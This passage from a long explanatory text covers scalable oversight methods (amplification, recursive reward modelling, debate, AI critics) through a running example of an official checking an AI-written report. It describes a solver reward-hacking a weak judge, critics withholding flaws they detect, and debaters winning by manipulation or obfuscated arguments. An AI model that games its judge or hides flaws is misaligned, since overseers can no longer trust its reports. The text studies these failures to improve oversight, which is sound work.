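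The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, H was a hand-written algorithm, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether people can break up real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. The simplest questions, such as where a single move leads, also always received a correct answer, which the ministry cannot count on.

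The method's key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy alone. Even a 10% improvement is enough to give X something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model should be easier to manage than people because they have no conflicting interests. The method also assumes that X's training covers every kind of sub-question it will receive, and that H combines the answers well without any outside measure of a good answer to correct H.

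Training discards the decomposition. The finished model may solve problems in a completely different way. This can make it more efficient, but it leaves the overseer no intermediate answers to inspect, so an official who received its report would have to trust the training.

### Recursive reward modelling

In reward modelling, a person rates an agent's work, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to earn high predicted ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) extends this to work that the person could not rate alone. A first agent learns a task that the person can judge directly, such as checking whether a source supports a sentence. It then helps the person rate a second agent on a harder task, such as writing a sub-report, and each later agent's work is rated with help from the agent before it. For an agent that writes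 novels, the helper might summarise the plot and assess how the characters develop.

The case for trusting the last agent resembles mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number from 1 up by proving it for 1 and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. A₁ does what the person intends because the person can judge its work directly. If A₍ₖ₋₁₎ does what the person intends, its help lets the person rate Aₖ accurately, so Aₖ also learns to do what the person intends. Trust in the tenth agent therefore depends on all nine before it.

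The argument relies on several assumptions:

- A reward model can learn what the person wants accurately enough.
- For many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.
- Each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge.
- The person has divided the evaluation so that it covers everything that matters.
- Mistakes do not keep growing from one level to the next.

To support the second assumption, Leike and colleagues use an example from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They accept that yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging an answer such as "yes, extend the programme" is as hard as answering the question. They reply that judging becomes easier than answering if the person also asks for an explanation. They also cite peer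 review as evidence that assessing research is often much easier than doing it. However, the *BMJ* experiment with planted errors showed that peer review can be unreliable.

The fourth assumption is that the smaller judgements leave out nothing important. If nobody assesses whether a report covers pupils who dropped out, training will not reward the agent for covering them. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. They offer this as an idea to investigate and report no test of it.

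The helper must be honest as well as competent. One of the method's challenges, according to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), is how well people can use transparency tools to prevent deceptive behaviour in the agent and the reward model.

### Whether small errors compound

Leike and colleagues call the accumulation of errors an important open question. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let eₖ be the share of judgements at level k that are wrong. Each level adds a share b of new mistakes, and each mistake at one level causes an average of a mistakes at the next:

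eₖ = a × eₖ₋₁ + b

If 1% of judgements at the first level are wrong and each later level adds another 1%, the error rates are:

| Mistakes caused by each mistake below (a) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 2.5% | 8.1% | 49% |

When a is below 1, the error rate levels off at b / (1 − a), which is 2% in the first row. Leike and colleagues hope to keep a below 1 by using groups of agents or agents trained to look for mistakes. Without such checks, a can easily exceed 1. In the task with 64 items, an answer for 32 moves ahead requires two correct answers for 16 moves ahead, so a is about 2.

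Christiano and colleagues built some checks into their decompositions. In a task about distances in a network, the algorithm queries X for the first point on the route, then looks up whether that point is next to the start. If it isn't, the algorithm records that it has no answer instead of passing on a wrong one. The official could do the same by opening the evaluation whenever an assistant's answer depends on it.

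### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged over 100,000 words. A program divided each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then merged the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated the merging until one summary remained, usually after three rounds. At each level the model also saw earlier summaries from the same level, as many as would fit.

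Hired labellers wrote example summaries and chose the better of two summaries written by the model. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received. The model wrote merged summaries from other summaries, so labellers could judge whether a merged summary was faithful to those but not whether it was faithful to the book. Reading and summarising a whole book took a labeller more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

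Although labellers did not need to read the books to train the model, someone had to read whole books to find out how well the training had worked. For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training, and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries.

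Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next. This is evidence that errors compound, though the models are now old. The most frequent and serious complaint was that the model confused characters, and the researchers think that joining summaries probably made this worse. In one summary of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, Mo dies in a crash and is later at a wedding. According to a labeller who had read the book, it is Finn who dies in the crash and then watches over her family as a ghost. Someone who had only the summaries could notice the contradiction but could not resolve it.

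Other errors left no contradiction. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeller with the same passage might well have approved this summary, and the error would have passed into every later level.

Training on every level worked no better than training on one merged summary and the passages below it, and the last model trained on every level was worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug. One possible reason is that labellers agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This matters for the inductive argument because poor work at one level made human judgement at the next less reliable. Further training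 on passages, however, usually improved the merged summaries above them.

The model also sometimes relied on memory instead of the level below. When the researchers gave it a copy of *Harry Potter* with many characters renamed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, a name the altered book no longer used for him. AI-Q's orchestrator may also have relied on memory with the article on Japanese consumers.

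### What larger context windows have changed

Anthropic's research system had a context limit of 200,000 tokens in 2025, about 100 times that of the GPT-3 models. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 133,000 tokens, so a model can now read the whole book at once and has a good chance of recognising the dance.

Larger context windows also make it easier to improve the labelling. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries as an aid and consulting the text when those summaries seemed confusing or contradictory. They chose the simpler method partly because their models had short context windows. An assistant with the whole book in its context could now answer a labeller's questions about it.

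The ministry's 240 sources would still not fit in a window of that size, and agents in OverclaimBench often left files untouched even when they had room for all of them. Larger windows have reduced the model's need to divide the work more than the official's need, because the official still has the same three hours.

### Judging one step without seeing the rest

Ought (2020), a non-profit research organisation, tested the human side of the idea without AI. It studied when a group can do complex thinking if each member sees only a small part of the problem, an approach called factored cognition. The researchers wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps.

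Judgements of the main claim without any supporting steps were no better than chance. When people judged the steps one or two levels below it, their combined verdicts did better than chance across a range of settings. The method separated some valid arguments from invalid ones because people noticed implausible steps in the arguments for false claims. Ought describes the analysis as exploratory and acknowledges that its methods have limitations. The experiment gives some evidence that people can judge parts usefully without seeing the whole, but these arguments were much shorter than a ministry report.

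The false figure of €200 per month of progress could pass this kind of check, with one person confirming the cost, another the gain and a third the division. If the first two answered "€400 per pupil enrolled" and "two months per pupil who finished", the third could see the error. Each answer therefore has to state the conditions that affect the next step, but its writer may not know what that step will be.

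Models can also fail when they combine correct parts. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which models that answered every sub-question correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Writing out the reasoning reduced this gap, and current models may do much better. But an overseer who checks only the sub-answers would miss such errors, however rare they are.

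Reppert and colleagues, who also worked at Ought, used decomposition to find and repair failures. They started with a simple program that answered questions about medical trials. They then compared its answers with correct ones, found the step that had failed, and divided or rewrote it. One task was to decide whether a trial had used a placebo. The first program chose one paragraph and answered from it, and was right for 71% of 48 trials. All 14 trials it got wrong had used a placebo, but the program had not found the paragraph that showed this most clearly. When the program instead answered the question for every paragraph and combined the answers, it was right 98% of the time.

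A more elaborate decomposition followed the researchers' own method of listing the groups in each trial and checking whether any had received a placebo, but it contributed almost nothing to the gain. Dividing a task in the way that seems natural to people does not always help a model. A simple search for words such as "placebo" was right 94% of the time, so this task may not have required much judgement.

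Another of their tasks is close to the ministry's problem. The program had to report how many participants in each group had followed the treatment, which would tell a reader about dropouts. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70%. In 80% of its errors, the first program wrongly reported that the paper did not mention this information. All of those errors came from choosing the wrong paragraph, so the step that answered the question never received the evidence. Without the trace, an overseer could not have told whether the paper lacked the information or the program had failed to find it.

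These gains show that visible steps help a developer who knows the correct answers, but not that an official without those answers could use the steps to judge a report.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Training can also use visible steps. In what Reppert and colleagues call process supervision, a model imitates steps that people have demonstrated or earns a reward for steps they approve of. Outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Reppert and colleagues argue that outcomes are a poor guide when the quality of an answer depends on its assumptions and evidence, as in policy advice. Rewarding outcomes may also encourage a model to exploit whatever the judges overlook.

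Early evidence came from school mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers in 2022. According to Reppert and colleagues, feedback on steps made the reasoning more accurate and easier to follow, but required more human labelling.

In 2026, both Wang, Feng and colleagues and Ko and colleagues found that agents often reach correct answers through faulty or unverified steps. Grading only the answers would reward those steps, which is a further reason to look at them.

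To reward steps, developers need someone or something that can judge them. DRIFT, run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 41% of the harmful steps in the hardest traces. Even that detection rate could be a useful deterrent if DRIFT checked every step. In the earlier example, fabricating a claim saved effort worth 0.2. If a checker caught 41% of fabrications, deducting just over 0.49 for each one caught would outweigh the effort saved. A perfect auditor who checked 22 claims in 300 would need to deduct 2.7. This calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that the checker's misses are random.

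A model might also learn to write steps that look good while reaching its answer in another way. Reppert and colleagues try to avoid this by having separate model calls carry out the steps, without training the whole chain on the final result. The steps then produce the answer, whereas iterated amplification discards them. Reppert and colleagues warned in 2023 that outcome-based training would eventually perform much better unless developers built better tools for supervising steps. If so, a company that keeps the steps visible may get weaker reports.

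### Tasks that resist division

Some questions stay difficult even when divided into much smaller ones. To decide whether to extend the programme, the official must judge how far results from qualified teachers apply to student tutors. Dividing that question produces others that experts may also disagree on, such as how much a tutor's training matters. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. They still consider decomposition useful if every part is easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research. They add that existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose uncertainties are correlated.

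Christiano and colleagues give an example to show that decomposition can work on such tasks. To compare two designs for a public transport system, a person could ask separately about costs, risks and how well each design serves different groups, then divide those questions further. The person still has to decide how much each consideration matters. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn these value judgements along with everything else. The example is plausible, but they did not test it.

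A theme can also disappear because each sign of it is minor. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which love or resentment builds through details too small to include in any chapter summary. At the ministry, each of the twelve sub-agents might read that one school had trouble fitting tutoring into its timetable, and leave it out as a local problem. The twelve cases together might be the best argument against extending the programme, but nobody would see them all.

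One remedy is to include the overseer's question at every level. Wu and colleagues tried this by adding a reader's question to each summarising step. In a sample of 100 questions, the final text clearly contained the right answer to 29, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The researchers marked the answers themselves, and the method requires processing the whole book again for each question. This approach would help the official only with questions they had thought of. Sub-agents asked to note any difficulty in running the programme would probably report the timetables, but those asked only about results and costs might not.

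Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would judge the work with the help of a method such as decomposition, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the experts'. The ministry could try this with old tutoring reports whose errors specialists have already found. One group of officials would receive only the final report, and another could also question assistants about it. Both groups should have the same three hours, because otherwise the second might do better just because it had more time.

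## Debate and AI critics

Even when a report is divided into smaller questions, somebody must still judge every part that matters. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method in which the overseer judges only one part. Two AI systems argue about a conclusion, and each turn narrows the argument to a smaller claim on which they disagree, until they reach one that the overseer can settle directly.

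Two debaters each state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge chooses the one who gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The method depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds.

Like iterated amplification, debate began as a training method. A system that has become honest through this training can give its answer without a debate. The ministry's official has one report from a system that may not have been trained this way, so the official would have to hold a debate about the report itself.

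### A dispute that ends at one table

Suppose the mathematics sub-report includes a table from the tutoring evaluation, but the orchestrator used only the headline figure. A defender argues for the report's recommendation and a challenger argues against it:

1. The defender says the ministry should extend the programme because a month of progress costs €200, less than the €250 limit.
2. The challenger says a month costs €400.
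3. The defender sets out its calculation. Tutoring costs €400 per pupil, each pupil gains two months, and €400 divided by two is €200.
4. The challenger accepts both figures and the division, but says that the figures cover different pupils.
5. The defender replies that two months is the average for everyone who enrolled.
6. The challenger points to the table.

The table shows that only half of the pupils who enrolled finished, and that the two-month average covers only that half. If the others gained nothing, the challenger's figure of €400 is right. The official decides in the challenger's favour after reading one table in one of the twelve sub-reports. If a debate takes 15 minutes, the official could judge eight debates in the 132 minutes left after reading the report.

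The defender cannot save its case by arguing that tutoring also improves attendance. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater that switches to a new argument loses, because it should have started with its best one. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument instead of covering every consideration.

A win for the challenger shows that the report has a fault, but a win for the defender is weaker evidence because the official has looked at only one of many possible objections. The defender's win supports the whole report only if the challenger was good enough to find the best objection. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can guess which of two professionals is better from the result of one game, without understanding the moves.

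Debate can also expose an omission that a claim checker would miss. The challenger could object that nobody studied how much pupils learn from student tutors, and the official could confirm this from the twelve briefs. But debate cannot supply evidence that neither debater has seen. If the search tool's snippet left out the condition about finishing the course, and neither debater opened the evaluation, both would argue from the same misleading text.

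### Why a few steps can be enough

Suppose the debaters disagree about the total cost of tutoring in 1,024 schools. The defender gives a total for each half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and the challenger picks a wrong one. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds the dispute is about one school's invoice, and with a million schools this would take 20 rounds.

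Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle disputes about how many prime numbers lie below a given limit. They prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. A judge who sees a single proposed answer and no opponent could decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that the judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, even for complex yes-or-no problems.

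These proofs assume an ideal case in which the challenger always finds the faulty half and the judge gets the last step right.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate by having two programs argue about which digit an image showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. However, pixels are unusually good evidence because a debater can choose which one to show but cannot change its colour, whereas a quotation from a sub-report can mislead even when it is accurate.

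### Early experiments with unread texts

The experiments closest to the official's situation used stories that the judges had not read in full. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed judges one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate.

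A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments by professional writers. The 16 judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could look through the story in that time. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with selected quotations but no arguments, and 72.2% when they also had arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that chance could explain.

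*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result. The judges never saw the story and relied on what the debaters wrote and quoted. Most of the debaters came from a university debating team. In each round, the debaters could reveal up to about 1.8% of an average story. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

The comparison was "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Because the stories were fiction, judges could do little better than guess between the two answers beforehand. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. But when GPT-4 took the experts' place, debate did no better than consultancy.

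*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises Michael and colleagues' explanation for the different results. In their debates, the judge could not read the story at all, but could ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they wanted. The paper also found that training debaters against each other made judges more accurate.

The last of the three reasons probably matters most to the official. Judges who can search a story themselves may spend time on the arguments that they could have used to read it, but judges who cannot search it have only the debaters' quotations as evidence. An official who has read none of the sub-reports is more like the judges who cannot search, although they can open any sub-report the debaters cite.

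The errors in Michael and colleagues' debates suggest that the official would also need a debater who raises the important evidence, and would need to avoid ending the debate too early. In 46% of wrong verdicts, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind. In the tutoring dispute, for example, an official who stopped at step 5 would not have seen the table.

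Later experiments replaced human debaters with stronger language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues again hid the text from the judge. Both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable, which is encouraging because more persuasive debaters could have misled the judges more easily.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. But when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. Debate seems to help more when it gives the judge new evidence than when it gives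 only new arguments about evidence the judge already has.

### What newer experiments have found

The consultant in these experiments is also less reliable than a real research system is likely to be. If a system is right 90% of the time, an official who always believes it will be right just as often, which is more often than the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with a tougher comparison, in which people could freely consult a leading model that nobody had told to defend a wrong answer. None of the oversight methods tested had an overall advantage over this free consultation.

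*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. It did not improve in the consultancy group (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

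| Experiment | What judges could read | Comparison | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Quotations, and the story for up to five minutes | No arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Arguments and quotations | One expert, wrong half the time | 74% | 84% |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Arguments | The same people before the debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

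Part of the gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment may be a return towards the 50% that guessing would give, because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group. The final accuracy of 57.6% would also be too low for the official to rely on. Confident verdicts were somewhat more reliable. When the researchers combined the debate group with another that had read the same kind of debate, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but their verdicts made up just over a quarter of the total.

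Replacing the official with a weaker AI judge might not help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although chance could explain that fall, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), however, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right about 78.5% of claims about COVID-19 after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

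Debaters can also win through presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories they hadn't read. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge towards the manipulative side and none away from it, so the average effect of such manipulations may be smaller.

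Judges in the same study were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because there were only four stories and the order within each never changed, so two of the stories may have been harder. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The study doesn't show that attention to evidence caused the difference, but an official still has good reason to ask both debaters for a table or a passage.

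The claim that lies are harder to defend may also fail for people who have no opinion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false claims in conversation with people. The models were equally persuasive on both sides when people were unsure, and the truth had an advantage only with people who were already confident of the true answer. An official who commissions a report because they don't know the answer is unsure, and so needs a good challenger even more.

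### When neither side can find the flaw

A challenger can know that a conclusion is false without being able to say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it appeared in debate experiments.

Suppose the defender's forecast of the national cost depends on 1,000 small assumptions. The challenger knows from the budget that the total is impossible, but would need months of work to find the wrong assumption. The rules require it to choose one, and if it chooses at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. Otherwise, the official sees a sound assumption and rules for the defender. The defender need not know where the error is either.

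The official cannot solve this by rejecting every long argument in which the challenger finds no specific flaw, because they would also reject a correct forecast with 1,000 sound assumptions.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. A debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that a factor exists, but no known method could find one in a reasonable time, so the challenger can only guess which range contains one and will usually guess wrong.

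One earlier solution required the defender to write out its whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part. This leaves the defender nowhere to hide a flaw, but it loses most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what the challenger has to do. The defender, which they call the prover, still divides its conclusion into smaller claims. The challenger, called the estimator, only has to say how likely those claims are to be true. The debate then goes as follows:

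1. The estimator gives a probability that the main conclusion is true.
2. The prover divides the conclusion into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for those claims.
4. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover earns more when the estimator's probability is further from the truth, but only if the prover correctly says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error falls to 0.01, so hiding the flaw earns the prover almost nothing.

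An estimator could unfairly cast a little doubt on every claim an honest prover makes. The prover can overcome this only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together.

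Suppose the conclusion is that most tutoring studies find the programme works, and eight of twelve do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each of the eight has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is 0.4, so the chance of two or more cannot exceed 20%. Here ρ is 4, as in the paper's example of drug studies. The national forecast is much less stable. If all 1,000 assumptions have to be right, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% doubt about each could be enough to overturn the conclusion.

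Under these rules, an honest estimator can on average beat a prover whose argument is false, without using vastly more computing power than the prover. The method also rejects some true conclusions, because an honest prover may have only an unstable argument for them. For an official, rejecting a good report usually does less harm than approving a bad one.

The guarantee is also limited to the average over many questions, so it is more useful for training a model than for approving one report. Each claim must divide into only a few smaller ones, because the estimator goes through every combination of true and false answers. Part of the computation grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims. This term is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their main theorem in a later version because the first version defined stability incorrectly.

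The stability condition partly answers the objection of Bowkis and colleagues about correlated evidence, because it assumes the worst case for how errors occur together. But the official can't learn from it how much weight to give twelve studies from one data set.

### AI critics and false alarms

In a simpler arrangement, one system does the work and another points out flaws in it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022) tested this and found that a model's critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. But the models sometimes seemed to detect that an answer was flawed without pointing this out in a critique. An official who receives no objections therefore cannot tell whether the critic found nothing or failed to report what it found.

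In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained critics to review computer code. The critics caught more errors than paid human reviewers, but they also reported errors that did not exist. People working with a critic raised fewer false alarms than the critic did alone.

One way to discourage silence is to reward the critic whenever it persuades the judge that an answer is wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on difficult mathematics problems. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

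Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is modest, closing about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training with correct answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak is more valuable. On open-ended research, a developer has no correct answers to check against, so would not know when accuracy begins to fall and training should stop.

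This reward encourages the critic to report flaws, but also to attack sound work. In early runs, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques that exceeded limits of up to 150 words, but they note that a short critique may leave out an explanation the judge needs. They also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solvers became more accurate, but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

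False alarms can use up all the time the critic was supposed to save. Suppose 15 of the ministry's 300 claims are false, and a critic objects to 80% of the false ones and 10% of the sound ones. The official receives about 40 objections, and only 12 are right. Checking them all at six minutes each would take four hours. The official could instead ask for the five most serious objections, each with the passage that proves it. The critic would then have to choose well, but the official could check all five in half an hour.

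According to Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that, without further training, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The ministry should therefore test a critic on old reports with known errors before relying on it.

### How the gap in ability affects oversight

Debate is supposed to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system, but it may not work for every capability gap. Engels and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes their work as estimating how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and a possibly misaligned model.

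They used four games: the party game Mafia, debate, a search for backdoors hidden in code, and wargames. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. In a fair game, a player whose rating is g points lower has this chance of winning:

1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

That gives 50% for equal players, 24% for a gap of 200 points and 9% for a gap of 400. The rules of an oversight game can favour the overseer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate had the highest success rate of the four at the same gap, but that success fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

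Those success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step more likely to succeed, but every extra step is another chance to fail. Suppose the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage at each step, and the strongest system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. Supervising the strongest system directly succeeds 50% of the time. With one system in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three systems in between, all four steps succeed only 52% of the time.

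These percentages assume that failures at different steps are independent. But at the ministry, an assistant that helps the official judge a debate might run on the same model as the debaters and miss the same flaw. The official's ability stays about the same when the developer releases a stronger model, so a method that worked with last year's system needs testing again with the new one.
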